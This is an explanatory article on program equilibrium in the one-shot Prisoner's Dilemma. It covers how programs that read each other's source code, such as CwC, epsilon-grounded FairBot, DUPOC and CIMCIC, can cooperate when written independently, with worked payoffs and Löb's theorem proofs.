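# Do independently written cooperative programs cooperate with each other?

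## Two programs that read each other before they choose

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other's source code and then picks an action in an ordinary game, called the base game. The two actions determine what the players earn. Economists and computer scientists have studied program games since the 1980s, mainly because they can make cooperation stable in a game where standard theory predicts that nobody cooperates. Tennenholtz wrote *Program Equilibrium* (2004) with software agents on the Internet in mind. Critch, Dennis and Russell apply the same model to human institutions, such as companies that can read each other's bylaws, in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022).

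### The base game

The usual base game is a single play of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Tennenholtz's illustration, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open their disks than if neither does, but each does best by keeping their own disk closed while the other's is open. Opening the disk is cooperating and keeping it closed is defecting. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses the following payoffs, with player 1's first in each cell:

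| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

All later examples use these numbers unless they state others.

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns more either way, and the same holds for player 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. It gives each player 1, although both would prefer the 3 that mutual cooperation gives them. In a game that repeats indefinitely, a player can punish a defection in a later round. A single play has no later round, so a player who wants to cooperate only if the other does cannot make their choice depend on the other's.

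### Choosing a program

Reading source code gives each program information about the other that a single play otherwise lacks. Tennenholtz traces the idea of programs reading each other to John von Neumann's observation that a machine can run a program as a set of instructions, and a program can also read it as a file.

There are now two games, one in which the designers choose programs and one in which the programs choose actions. The notation p(q) means the action that program p outputs after reading program q. If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, the actions are p(q) and q(p), and the table above gives the payoffs. The simplest programs ignore what they read. CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. If the designers could choose only between these two, the program game would be the Prisoner's Dilemma again.

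A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the designers' game, meaning a pair of programs (p, q) that are best responses to each other. No other program would earn player 1 more against q than p does, and no other program would earn player 2 more against p than q does. A player considering a switch in the base game takes the other player's action as fixed, but here only the other player's program is fixed, and its action may change because it reads the new code.

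Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when programs can read each other's source code, although reading the code adds other equilibria. No program earns more than 1 against DefectBot, so two DefectBots are in equilibrium. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that for any equilibrium of the base game in which the players do not randomise, replacing each action with the program that always plays it gives a program equilibrium.

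Many of the programs in this literature refer to their own source code, but a program cannot simply contain a complete copy of itself, since that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Most papers avoid the difficulty by giving each program its own code along with its opponent's. This is convenient but not necessary. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, demonstrates this with an algorithm in plain English, which consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions tell the reader to check that the first part of the other algorithm matches the quoted text, and that the rest is the same text again in quotation marks. The algorithm thus checks every character of a copy of itself while quoting only half of them. Howard also wrote it as a 37-line BASIC program, in which 18 lines of data repeat the 18 lines of instructions.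 A program that prints its own source code, called a quine, uses a related trick.

A program may also never stop. An obvious way to play is to run the opponent's program and respond to what it does. If both players submit such a program, each runs the other endlessly and neither produces an action. Authors deal with this in different ways. Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops, which always halt. Howard imposes a time limit. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, assigns each player a default action for when the program gives no valid answer, and Oesterheld suggests defection as the default. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, leave the payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt and count only programs that do halt against each other. The choice of convention can affect the results. In a coordination game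 that Rubinstein describes, some machine best-responds to every possible opponent if the two players have the same default action, but no machine does if their defaults differ.

### Cooperate with Copies

The oldest program that sustains cooperation is also the simplest. Cooperate with Copies, or CwC, compares two texts:

```
CwC:
  if the opponent's code is identical to mine, cooperate
  otherwise, defect
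```

Several people arrived at this result. Preston McAfee had it in an unpublished 1984 paper, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Howard, who named the program MIRROR, learned of McAfee's paper only when the 1988 article was about to go to print. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz each presented the result again. Another common name for the program, CliqueBot, comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014).

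Two copies of CwC cooperate and earn 3 each. If player 1 switches to any other program while player 2 keeps CwC, the two texts differ, so CwC defects. Player 1 then earns 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, both less than 3. The same goes for player 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The dominance argument for defection is still valid, but it compares actions while holding the opponent's action fixed. Here, a player who switches away from CwC changes the opponent's action from cooperation to defection.

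Howard made the same point with an imaginary tournament of five copies of CwC and five of DefectBot, in which every entrant meets every other once. With the payoffs above, each DefectBot earns 1 in each of nine games, for a total of 9. Each CwC also earns 1 against the five DefectBots but 3 against its four twins, for a total of 17. (Howard's own table paid 2 for mutual cooperation, which made it 13 against 9.)

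The same device can support outcomes other than mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce a given pair of average payoffs exactly when the players can reach that pair by randomising independently and each receives at least what they could guarantee themselves against an opponent trying to minimise their payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that guaranteed payoff is 1. For example, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time, giving them average payoffs of 1.8 and 3.4 respectively. The first player accepts this because the other's program always defects against any text but the agreed one. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, after similar results for repeated games. The proof relies throughout on all players submitting the same text.

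### How a space breaks it

Howard saw the weakness at once. Copy the BASIC program, add some spaces to one line, and change the matching line of data. The new program recognises itself as well as the old one did, but the two do not recognise each other. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Oesterheld gives another example, in which the second author merely states the rule the other way round:

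```
CwC′:
  if the opponent's code is different from mine, defect
  otherwise, cooperate
```

Anyone reading the two programs would say that their authors had the same idea. When they meet, each finds a text unlike its own, and both defect. With CooperateBot and DefectBot added, the program in each row earns the following against the program in each column:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CwC | CwC′ |
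|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CwC** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **CwC′** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A pair of CwCs is an equilibrium, and so is a pair of CwC′s. A mixed pair is not, since either designer could raise their payoff from 1 to 3 by adopting the other's version. If both switched at once, their programs would still differ and each designer would still get 1.

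Designers who can talk beforehand can easily solve this by agreeing on a text. In the interview, Oesterheld worries about people who write their programs separately, perhaps years apart, and for tasks more complicated than a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Their programs would match exactly only by luck. Barasz and colleagues expected a population of such programs to resemble a war between incompatible cliques.

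Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that programs that differ in everything else could still cooperate. This helps, but the subroutines must still match character for character. A program could instead carry a list of approved programs, but it would defect against any program its author had not thought of. Barasz and colleagues point out that the author has to work out in advance which programs belong on the list and make sure that each would cooperate with the program that carries it.

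Comparing what the programs *do* seems more natural. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) consider a program that cooperates if its opponent behaves the same way it does, and note that no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. They instead use a restricted language of decision trees, in which a player's move can depend on conditions about the other's moves, and look for outcomes that satisfy everyone's conditions at once. Barasz and colleagues object that there are often several such outcomes, or none, so the method does not always determine what a program should play.

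Even a perfect test of behaviour would not match CwC with CwC′, because they behave differently. Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, noticed that CwC cooperates when it reads the text of CwC, while CwC′ defects. They are "the same program" in the sense that their authors were trying to do the same thing, which is surprisingly hard to write down as a property of the code.

### What "robust" means

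Most later work has looked for robust programs, whose cooperation depends on what the opponent does and not on how its code is written. Some of these programs run the opponent to see how it acts, and others search for a mathematical proof about it. Authors define "robust" slightly differently. Barasz and colleagues call cooperation robust if it does not require identical source code. Cooper and colleagues call simulating programs relatively robust, in particular because they respond the same way to any two programs that behave identically.

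Robustness is not a formal solution concept like Nash equilibrium. Oesterheld, who used the word in the title of his 2018 paper, *Robust program equilibrium*, conceded this on AXRP, though he said that many people find the intuition compelling and that there are concrete arguments that one program is more robust than another. A game theorist who came to the poster for his paper with Cooper and Conitzer had found the lack of a formal definition strange. The intuition is also unclear in some cases: an extra space in an opponent's code should plainly make no difference, but Oesterheld did not know how a robust program should treat an opponent that cooperates 95 per cent of the time.

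So a theorem can establish which particular opponents a program cooperates with, but not that the program is robust regardless of opponent. One can check cooperation pair by pair.

### When a mixed pair is an equilibrium

Two programs are compatible if both cooperate when they meet. This is different from a program cooperating with a copy of itself, and from a pair of programs being an equilibrium. CwC and CwC′ each cooperate with their own copies, and each pair of copies is an equilibrium, but CwC and CwC′ are incompatible with each other. Programs can also be compatible without cooperating with their own copies. Howard observed that one could write two programs, P and Q, that recognise each other but not themselves. If they defect against everything they do not recognise, P and Q are compatible, and they form an equilibrium for the same reason that two CwCs do, but two copies of P defect.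 Two CooperateBots are compatible but not in equilibrium, because either player could switch to DefectBot and earn 4.

If A and B are compatible, so that each player earns 3, and it is also true that no program can earn more than 3 against either of them, then (A, B) is a program equilibrium. Player 1 could gain only by replacing A with a program that earns more than 3 against B, and player 2 could gain only by replacing B with one that earns more than 3 against A.

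The condition has to hold for both programs. A program that cooperates with anything that cooperates with it and CooperateBot will cooperate with each other, but the player facing CooperateBot gives up the 4 it could get by defecting.

To earn more than 3, a player must sometimes defect while the opponent cooperates. A program that never cooperates with a defector rules this out immediately. For a program that sometimes cooperates at random, the author has to show by calculation that a defector would earn no more than 3 on average.

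The condition applies to A and B separately, so existing proofs can be reused. A proof that two copies of A cooperate in equilibrium also shows that no program earns more than 3 against A, because otherwise one of the two players would switch to it. The same goes for B. Oesterheld's 2022 note relies on this. Earlier papers had shown that no program can earn more than the mutual-cooperation payoff against any of four robust programs of quite different design, so the note had only to show that every mixed pair among the four cooperates.

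## Programs that simulate the opponent and sometimes cooperate outright

CwC depends on its opponent's exact text. A program that runs its opponent can respond to the resulting action instead. The obvious version has two steps:

```
Naive program:
  run the opponent's program on my own code
  output whatever it outputs
```

This program cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. As Oesterheld explained on AXRP, it would even work well if one player submitted it before the other player submitted a program. The second player would have a reason to cooperate, since a program earns 3 by always cooperating with it and only 1 by always defecting. But if both players submit it, the two programs run each other in an endless loop.

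### Ending the loop at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the loop by adding one line. The program is ε-grounded FairBot, or εGFB, where ε (epsilon) is a probability that the designer chooses, usually a small one:

```
εGFB:
  with probability ε, cooperate
  otherwise, run the opponent's program on my own code
    and output whatever it outputs
```

The same program had appeared earlier in the forum thread *prisoners dilemma with visible source code*, which announced a tournament in 2013. A participant posted it under the name MimicBot and asked whether there was any literature on it.

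Suppose player 1 submits εGFB with ε = 0.1 and player 2 submits it with ε = 0.01. Each run draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates outright if the number is below its own ε. Player 1's move might come about like this:

| Run | Whose program | Number drawn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1's | 0.52, not below 0.1 | starts run 2 |
| 2 | Player 2's | 0.31, not below 0.01 | starts run 3 |
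| 3 | Player 1's | 0.07, below 0.1 | cooperates |

Run 2 copies the cooperation of run 3, run 1 copies run 2, and player 1 cooperates.

Run 2 is only a simulation. Player 2's actual move comes from a separate run of player 2's program, which draws new numbers and may start a much longer chain. That chain also ends in cooperation. The only action that any run produces by itself is cooperation, and all the other runs copy it. The random numbers therefore affect how long the chain is but not what comes out of it, and two εGFBs always cooperate, however small ε is. (This argument would fail if one designer had made the program defect outright with probability ε.)

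### When the designers choose different probabilities

Two people who both thought of εGFB would probably choose different values of ε. If player 1 uses ε1 and player 2 uses ε2, the chance that n runs of each program pass without an outright cooperation is ((1−ε1)(1−ε2))^n. This shrinks towards zero as n grows if at least one of the values is above zero, so the chain ends with probability 1. Cooper and colleagues prove a similar result for a broader family of simulating programs, in which players may have different values of ε as long as each is above zero.

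With two players, one program's ε can be zero. An εGFB with ε = 0 is the naive program, which never ends a chain itself. But if the opponent's ε is 0.1, every second run has a one-in-ten chance of ending the chain. The naive program is therefore compatible with every εGFB whose ε is above zero, though not with a copy of itself.

The values of ε also determine how long the programs take. Let R1 be the expected number of runs in a chain that begins with player 1's program, counting that first run, and let R2 be the same for player 2. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that each call to εGFB leads on average to 1−ε further calls. (With several opponents to simulate, the calls can multiply instead of dying out.) So there is always one run, and with probability 1−ε1 it starts a chain that begins with player 2's program:

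```
R1 = 1 + (1−ε1) R2
R2 = 1 + (1−ε2) R1
```

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

```
R1 = (2−ε1) / (ε1 + ε2 − ε1ε2)
```

If player 1 chooses 0.1 and player 2 chooses 0.01, this is 1.9 divided by 0.109, or about 17 runs. If both choose 0.01, it is 1.99 divided by 0.0199, which is exactly 100. When the two values are equal, the formula reduces to 1/ε. The table shows the expected number of runs in player 1's chain for some other pairs:

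| | ε2 = 0 | ε2 = 0.01 | ε2 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ε1 = 0** | never ends | 200 | 20 |
| **ε1 = 0.01** | 199 | 100 | 18 |
| **ε1 = 0.1** | 19 | 17 | 10 |

The number of runs depends mostly on the larger of the two programs' probabilities of cooperating outright. If one program uses 0.01 and the other uses 0.1, they need about 18 runs on average, compared with 100 if both use 0.01.

### How large ε can be

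Cooperating outright is risky because the opponent may defect. DefectBot gets 4 when εGFB cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, for an average of 4ε + (1−ε) = 1+3ε. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so a player facing εGFB gains nothing by switching to DefectBot as long as 1+3ε ≤ 3, or ε ≤ 2/3.

A player could also switch to a program that defects only some of the time. Suppose this program cooperates with probability q when it reads εGFB's code. It reads the same code whether εGFB is simulating it or it is making its actual move, so it cannot cooperate more often in the simulation. εGFB then cooperates with probability ε + (1−ε)q. In the payoff table, a player starts from 1, gains 3 if the other player cooperates, and loses 1 by cooperating. The program's average payoff is therefore

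```
1 + 3(ε + (1−ε)q) − q  =  1 + 3ε + (2−3ε)q
```

If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff increases with q and reaches 3 when q is 1, so no program can do better than always cooperating. At exactly 2/3 every program earns 3, and above 2/3 DefectBot does best. If the rules count failing to halt as defection, a program that never halts does no better than DefectBot, because εGFB's simulation of it would not halt either, and εGFB would also count as defecting except when it cooperated outright.

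The limit depends on the payoffs, and checking DefectBot alone is not always enough to find it. Another common version of the Prisoner's Dilemma pays 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. With these payoffs, DefectBot earns more than the 3 from mutual cooperation only if ε exceeds 1/2. But if ε is 0.4, a program that defects one time in ten earns 3.014, which is also slightly more than 3. The same calculation as before gives a limit of 1/3.

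Since the condition applies to each program separately, the two designers do not have to agree on anything. In the 2022 note, Oesterheld states that, with the usual payoffs, the pair is an equilibrium in which both players cooperate if ε1 and ε2 both lie between 0 and 2/3 and at least one is above zero. An εGFB with ε = 0.8 would still be compatible with all of these programs, but its opponent could earn 3.4 by switching to DefectBot.

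Choosing ε within the permitted range involves a trade-off. Against DefectBot, εGFB earns 0 when it cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, an average of 1−ε. A designer who expects many defectors will therefore want a small ε, while one who is short of computing time will want a larger one. Setting ε to zero loses nothing against DefectBot, but the program then halts only if the other player's program ends the loop. If both designers choose zero, neither program halts.

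### Tit for tat in an imagined repeated game

Tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld presents εGFB as tit for tat adapted to a single play.

A chain of εGFB runs resembles a repeated game between two tit-for-tat players, but in reverse order. When player 1 cooperates in round 5, it is copying player 2's action in round 4, which copied player 1's action in round 3, and so on back to round 1, where a player cooperated without having seen anything. The last εGFB run to start corresponds to round 1, and each earlier run copies the run it started, so it corresponds to the next round. If both programs use the same ε, the number of runs has the same distribution as the number of rounds in a game that stops after each round with probability ε. However, the programs receive a payoff only for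 the final round.

The figure for DefectBot can also be read this way. A player who always defects against tit for tat earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round. The first round is also the last with probability ε, so the player's average payoff in the final round is again 1+3ε.

Oesterheld uses the same construction to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for a single play, and proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies. One such property is exploitability, meaning how much more an opponent can earn than the player using the strategy. For example, DefectBot earns 1+3ε against εGFB, which earns 1−ε, a gap of 4ε. On AXRP, Filan noticed that the construction does not work for strategies that depend on the player's own last action as well as the opponent's, because each run reveals only one of the opponent's actions. Win-stay, lose-switch is such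 a strategy, since it repeats its last action if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected. Oesterheld agreed that the restriction was severe.

### Differences that do no harm, and some that do

CwC and CwC′ defect against each other because their authors wrote the same rule differently. Two εGFBs cannot fail this way because neither compares any text. Spaces, variable names and the order of the clauses do not affect what a program outputs when another program runs it. The two programs can even be in different languages, provided that each can run code written in the other's language. Oesterheld has written a version in Racket, a dialect of Lisp, and *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives one in Python.

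The designers can also generate their random choices differently. The Python version draws a number between 0 and 1 and compares it with ε. A version in Oesterheld's 2022 note reads a stream of random bits and cooperates outright if the first n are all zero, so ε is 1/2ⁿ, or a little under 0.01 when n = 7. These two versions would cooperate with each other.

Each run needs fresh random numbers. If both programs restart their random number generators from a fixed seed at the beginning of every run, each program repeats its own number every time. The chain of simulations then never ends unless one of those two numbers is below its program's ε.

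Time limits are more likely to cause trouble. The 2013 tournament allowed each program ten seconds. A program that ran out of time received the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent received the payoff for facing a defector, so a timeout was bad for both. Two εGFBs with ε = 0.01 need 100 runs on average, but a limit that allowed only 100 runs would cut off about 37 per cent of chains. A limit that allowed 1,000 runs would cut off only about one chain in 23,000.

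A designer may also build a time limit into the program. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to one second, copies the result if there is one, and otherwise defects. Apart from the timer it is the naive program, but the timer can prevent it from cooperating with εGFB. If ε = 0.01 and one second is enough for 100 runs of εGFB, BudgetBot times out and defects about 37 per cent of the time. In εGFB's own chain of simulations, the simulated BudgetBot times out almost as often, and εGFB copies its defection. The two chains are independent, so often only one of the players defects, and both cooperate only about 40 per cent of the time. With ε = 0.1 and the same timer, BudgetBot would time out less than once in 30,000 games. Whether the two programs are compatible in practice therefore depends on ε and the time limit, which their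 designers chose separately.

εGFB is also no help against an opponent that insists on a particular text. CwC reads an unfamiliar program and defects. εGFB copies the defection unless it cooperates outright, and so does no better than it would against DefectBot.

### The cost of going back and forth

Filan objected on AXRP that this simulation seemed wasteful. The smaller ε is, the longer two εGFBs simulate each other without gaining any new information. Programs that instead search for a proof that they will both cooperate can stop once they find one.

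Oesterheld thought the complaint was basically right, but replied that a computer need not carry out every call. A compiler, the software that translates source code into machine instructions, often simplifies a program along the way. A sophisticated compiler could detect that nothing happens until one of the runs cooperates outright, and then draw the length of the chain at random, with the correct probabilities, instead of starting the runs one by one. For two εGFBs, the chain always ends in cooperation and all the other runs only copy that result, so the compiler could output cooperation immediately.

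Filan said that such a compiler would be checking for proofs. Oesterheld agreed, but said the compiler would look only for a few specific kinds of proof, as ordinary compilers presumably do, and would not need a general proof searcher.

Filan also suggested a version of εGFB that first checks whether the opponent's text is identical to its own or to the ordinary εGFB's, and cooperates immediately if it is. Filan pointed out that an extra space would defeat this check. But the program would then simulate its opponent, whereas CwC defects when the texts differ, so the space would only slow the program down.

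A simpler way to save time is to raise ε. When two copies play each other, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the average number of runs from 100 to ten. It also lowers each copy's payoff against DefectBot from 0.99 to 0.9.

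## Programs that search for a proof, against each other and against simulators

εGFB finds out what its opponent will do by running it. A program can also answer this question without running anything, by searching for a mathematical proof that the opponent's code leads to cooperation. The simplest program that does so is DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

```
DUPOC:
  if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DUPOC, cooperate
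  otherwise, defect
```

PA stands for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Vladimir Slepnev studied the program in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues published it under the name FairBot.

No algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof, so DUPOC, taken literally, is not a program. Oesterheld sets this aside and imagines an unlimited search that always gives the right answer. A real program has to stop searching at some proof length, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two copies still cooperate if that limit is high enough.

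### How arithmetic can describe programs

The axioms of PA fix how addition and multiplication work and allow proof by induction: if 0 has a property, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. A PA proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic.

PA is only about numbers, but a program is text, and any text can be coded as a number. The steps a computer takes when it runs the program then become calculations with such numbers, so "DUPOC cooperates with DefectBot" is a statement of arithmetic, though a very long one. The programming language does not matter, since PA can describe any computation. If a program halts and cooperates, PA can always prove it, because a list of the program's steps amounts to a proof. PA can also prove some facts that hold for every input, such as that DefectBot always defects.

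Proofs are texts, so they also have code numbers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes "PA proves P", a claim that people make about PA from the outside, from the matching sentence inside arithmetic, that some number codes a PA proof of P. Logicians write the arithmetic sentence as □P, and it can appear in a PA proof like any other statement about numbers.

If PA proves only true statements, as nearly all mathematicians believe, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program earns more than 3 against it. DUPOC cooperates with CooperateBot, because PA can easily prove that CooperateBot cooperates. It defects against DefectBot, because PA has no proof of the false statement that DefectBot cooperates.

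### Löb's theorem

It is much less clear what DUPOC does against a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. Mutual cooperation fits that rule, and mutual defection seems to fit it equally well. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks. After five minutes of discussion, about 95 per cent guessed that the copies would defect.

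Most of them were thinking of an endless regress, in which proving that the second copy cooperates would require first proving that the second copy finds a proof that the first copy cooperates, and so on. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* describes another tempting argument, that neither copy will move first because neither has any code for taking a "leap of faith".

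Both arguments are wrong, and the two copies cooperate. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

```
If PA proves (□P → P), then PA proves P.
```

The arrow means "if ... then". In words, if PA can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true", then PA can prove P.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □P → P ("if P has a proof, then P is true") only when it can prove P. This is surprising because a proof is supposed to establish that a statement is true, so it seems that PA should be able to prove □P → P for every P. But if it could, it could also prove every P, including 0 = 1.

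When P is 0 = 1, Löb's theorem gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Since 0 = 1 is false, □P → P then means that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, which is to say that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem implies that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about PA:

- If PA proves X, it also proves □X, because PA can check a proof line by line.
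- PA can prove that such checking always works, so it proves □X → □□X.
- PA can prove that if X → Y and X both have proofs, then so does Y.

It also needs a sentence Ψ (psi) that refers to its own provability, which one can construct by a trick similar to the one behind a quine. PA proves each of these lines, where ↔ means "if and only if":

```
1.  Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P)        how Ψ was constructed
2.  □Ψ → □(□Ψ → P)      from line 1
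3.  □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □P)     from line 2, by combining proofs
4.  □Ψ → □□Ψ            PA can check proofs
5.  □Ψ → □P             from lines 3 and 4
6.  □P → P              the theorem's assumption
7.  □Ψ → P              from lines 5 and 6
8.  Ψ                   from lines 1 and 7
9.  □Ψ                  because PA has proved line 8
10. P                   from lines 7 and 9
```

The self-reference in line 1 replaces the endless regress. Critch and colleagues admit that Ψ is hard to relate to anything the two programs do. They conjecture that a more illuminating proof exists, one that refers to itself as a whole and doesn't need Ψ.

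### Two DUPOCs

With the theorem in hand, the case of two identical DUPOCs takes three lines. Let P be the statement "DUPOC cooperates with DUPOC".

```
1. PA proves □P → P      DUPOC cooperates if P has a proof
2. PA proves P           Löb's theorem
3. DUPOC cooperates      because P has a proof
```

Line 1 follows from DUPOC's code alone and does not assume that a proof of P exists. Mutual defection, which had seemed possible, cannot happen because it would require P to have no proof, and P has one.

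This argument does not depend on cooperation being the better outcome. As Oesterheld pointed out on AXRP, the two actions are only labels, and two copies will both take whichever action they search for a proof of. CUPOD is a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. By the same argument, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other.

The three-line proof has a weakness that matters when the designers work separately. It treats "DUPOC cooperates" and "DUPOC's opponent cooperates" as the same statement, which is correct only if the two programs have the same text. Barasz and colleagues therefore give a second proof for two different implementations, DUPOC1 and DUPOC2. Let A be the statement that DUPOC1 cooperates with DUPOC2, and B the statement that DUPOC2 cooperates with DUPOC1. PA proves each line:

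```
1. □B → A                      definition of DUPOC1
2. □A → B                      definition of DUPOC2
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B)    a proof of both gives a proof of each
4. □(A and B) → (A and B)      from lines 1, 2 and 3
5. A and B                     Löb's theorem
```

Barasz and colleagues call this a Löbian circle. It depends only on how the two programs are defined, so they can be written in different programming languages, or even use different ways of coding programs as numbers. Two CwCs that differed in either way would defect against each other.

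The Löbian circle also works for other pairs of programs. If PA can prove that a proof of mutual cooperation would lead both programs to cooperate, then by Löb's theorem they cooperate.

Computers have checked these arguments too. Barasz and colleagues wrote a program that works out how DUPOC and similar programs behave against one another. Duclaux and colleagues used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove that length-limited DUPOCs cooperate. They credit A. M. Berns with a Lean version of the theory without the length limit.

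### CIMCIC and its copies

DUPOC requires a proof that its opponent cooperates, with no conditions attached. Critch and colleagues proposed a program that asks for less, called CIMCIC, for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent":

```
CIMCIC:
  if PA proves "if CIMCIC cooperates with the opponent,
    then the opponent cooperates with CIMCIC", cooperate
  otherwise, defect
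```

When CIMCIC plays an exact copy, both halves of the conditional are the same statement. PA can prove "if P, then P" in a line or so for any P, so each copy finds its proof and cooperates. The argument does not need Löb's theorem.

A conditional is also true when its first half is false. If PA could prove that CIMCIC defects against some opponent, it could therefore prove the conditional as well, whatever the opponent did. CIMCIC would then cooperate, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA proves only true statements, it can never prove that CIMCIC defects, even against DefectBot.

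The loophole does not let other programs exploit CIMCIC either. Duclaux and colleagues explain that CIMCIC cooperates only if the conditional has a proof, which means the conditional is true. When CIMCIC cooperates, the first half of the conditional is true, so the second half must be true too, and the opponent cooperates. No program can therefore earn more than 3 against CIMCIC.

If two people write CIMCIC separately, the two halves of the conditional are no longer the same statement. Oesterheld said on AXRP that a proof would still be easy to find if the programs differed only in trivial ways, such as spacing. One such proof begins by supposing that CIMCIC1 cooperates. Its search has then succeeded, so PA can prove its cooperation by listing the steps. A provable statement follows from anything, so PA can also prove "if CIMCIC2 cooperates, then CIMCIC1 cooperates". CIMCIC2 searches for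 a proof of this conditional, so it cooperates.

PA can carry out all of this reasoning, so it proves "if CIMCIC1 cooperates, then CIMCIC2 cooperates", the conditional that CIMCIC1 needs. CIMCIC1 therefore cooperates, and the same argument with the names exchanged shows that CIMCIC2 does too.

### DUPOC against CIMCIC

The two designers may also have chosen different conditions. Let M be the statement that CIMCIC cooperates with DUPOC, and D the statement that DUPOC cooperates with CIMCIC. PA proves each of these lines:

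```
1. M → □M     PA can check a successful search
2. □M → D     definition of DUPOC
3. M → D      from lines 1 and 2
```

Line 3 is the conditional that CIMCIC searches for, so CIMCIC cooperates. PA can then prove that CIMCIC cooperates, so DUPOC finds the proof it needs and cooperates too.

Critch and colleagues, who work with length-limited searches, prove this result with a Löbian circle instead. A proof that both programs cooperate would contain a proof of M, which DUPOC needs, and would give a proof of M → D, which CIMCIC needs. Since such a proof would lead both programs to cooperate, a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches implies that they do cooperate.

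### Proof searchers against εGFB

In every pair so far, both programs search for proofs. In a 2022 note, Oesterheld proves that DUPOC and CIMCIC are also compatible with εGFB, which does not search for proofs.

Let E be the statement that εGFB cooperates with DUPOC, and let D now be the statement that DUPOC cooperates with εGFB. PA proves each line:

```
1. □E → D     definition of DUPOC
2. D → E      definition of εGFB
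3. □E → E     from lines 1 and 2
4. E          Löb's theorem
```

Line 1 is DUPOC's rule that it cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. Line 2 holds because εGFB either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC's action, so it cooperates if DUPOC does. Line 3 joins these two conditionals into the form that Löb's theorem requires, and line 4 is the result. Since PA proves E, DUPOC's search succeeds and DUPOC cooperates. εGFB then cooperates too, whether or not it runs DUPOC.

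εGFB runs DUPOC at most once, and DUPOC reasons about εGFB without running it, so there is no long chain of simulations. When two εGFBs with ε = 0.01 play each other, computing one player's move takes 100 runs on average. Computing εGFB's move against DUPOC takes at most two, counting its own run. However, DUPOC's run includes a proof search, which may be far more work than 100 simulations.

The proof also holds when ε is zero. The naive program, whose ε is zero, cooperates with DUPOC because DUPOC finishes its search without running a simulation, which gives the naive program an action to copy.

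The proof for CIMCIC is shorter and, as in CIMCIC's game against its own copy, doesn't need Löb's theorem. If CIMCIC cooperates with εGFB, then εGFB cooperates with CIMCIC, again because εGFB either cooperates outright or copies its opponent. PA can prove this conditional directly from εGFB's code. CIMCIC searches for a proof of this conditional, so it cooperates, and so does εGFB.

When Oesterheld explained this pair on AXRP, Filan wondered whether one would also have to prove the reverse conditional, that if εGFB cooperates then CIMCIC does. Oesterheld answered that CIMCIC does not need that proof, and that nobody would submit a program that searched for it. Such a program would be easy to exploit because it would cooperate with DefectBot. DefectBot never cooperates, so "if DefectBot cooperates, then I cooperate" is true, and PA can prove it.

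These compatible pairs are also equilibria. Neither designer can gain by switching programs, because no program earns more than 3 against DUPOC or CIMCIC, or against εGFB if ε is at most 2/3. Oesterheld finds the results reassuring because the programs' designers wanted them to cooperate more robustly than CwC. CwC itself is incompatible with all of them.

### Why facing εGFB is like facing a copy

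Oesterheld explains these results by saying that playing against εGFB is like playing against a copy of oneself. A deterministic program's copy always takes the same action as the program. εGFB also always matches the program's cooperation, and it matches defection with probability 1−ε.

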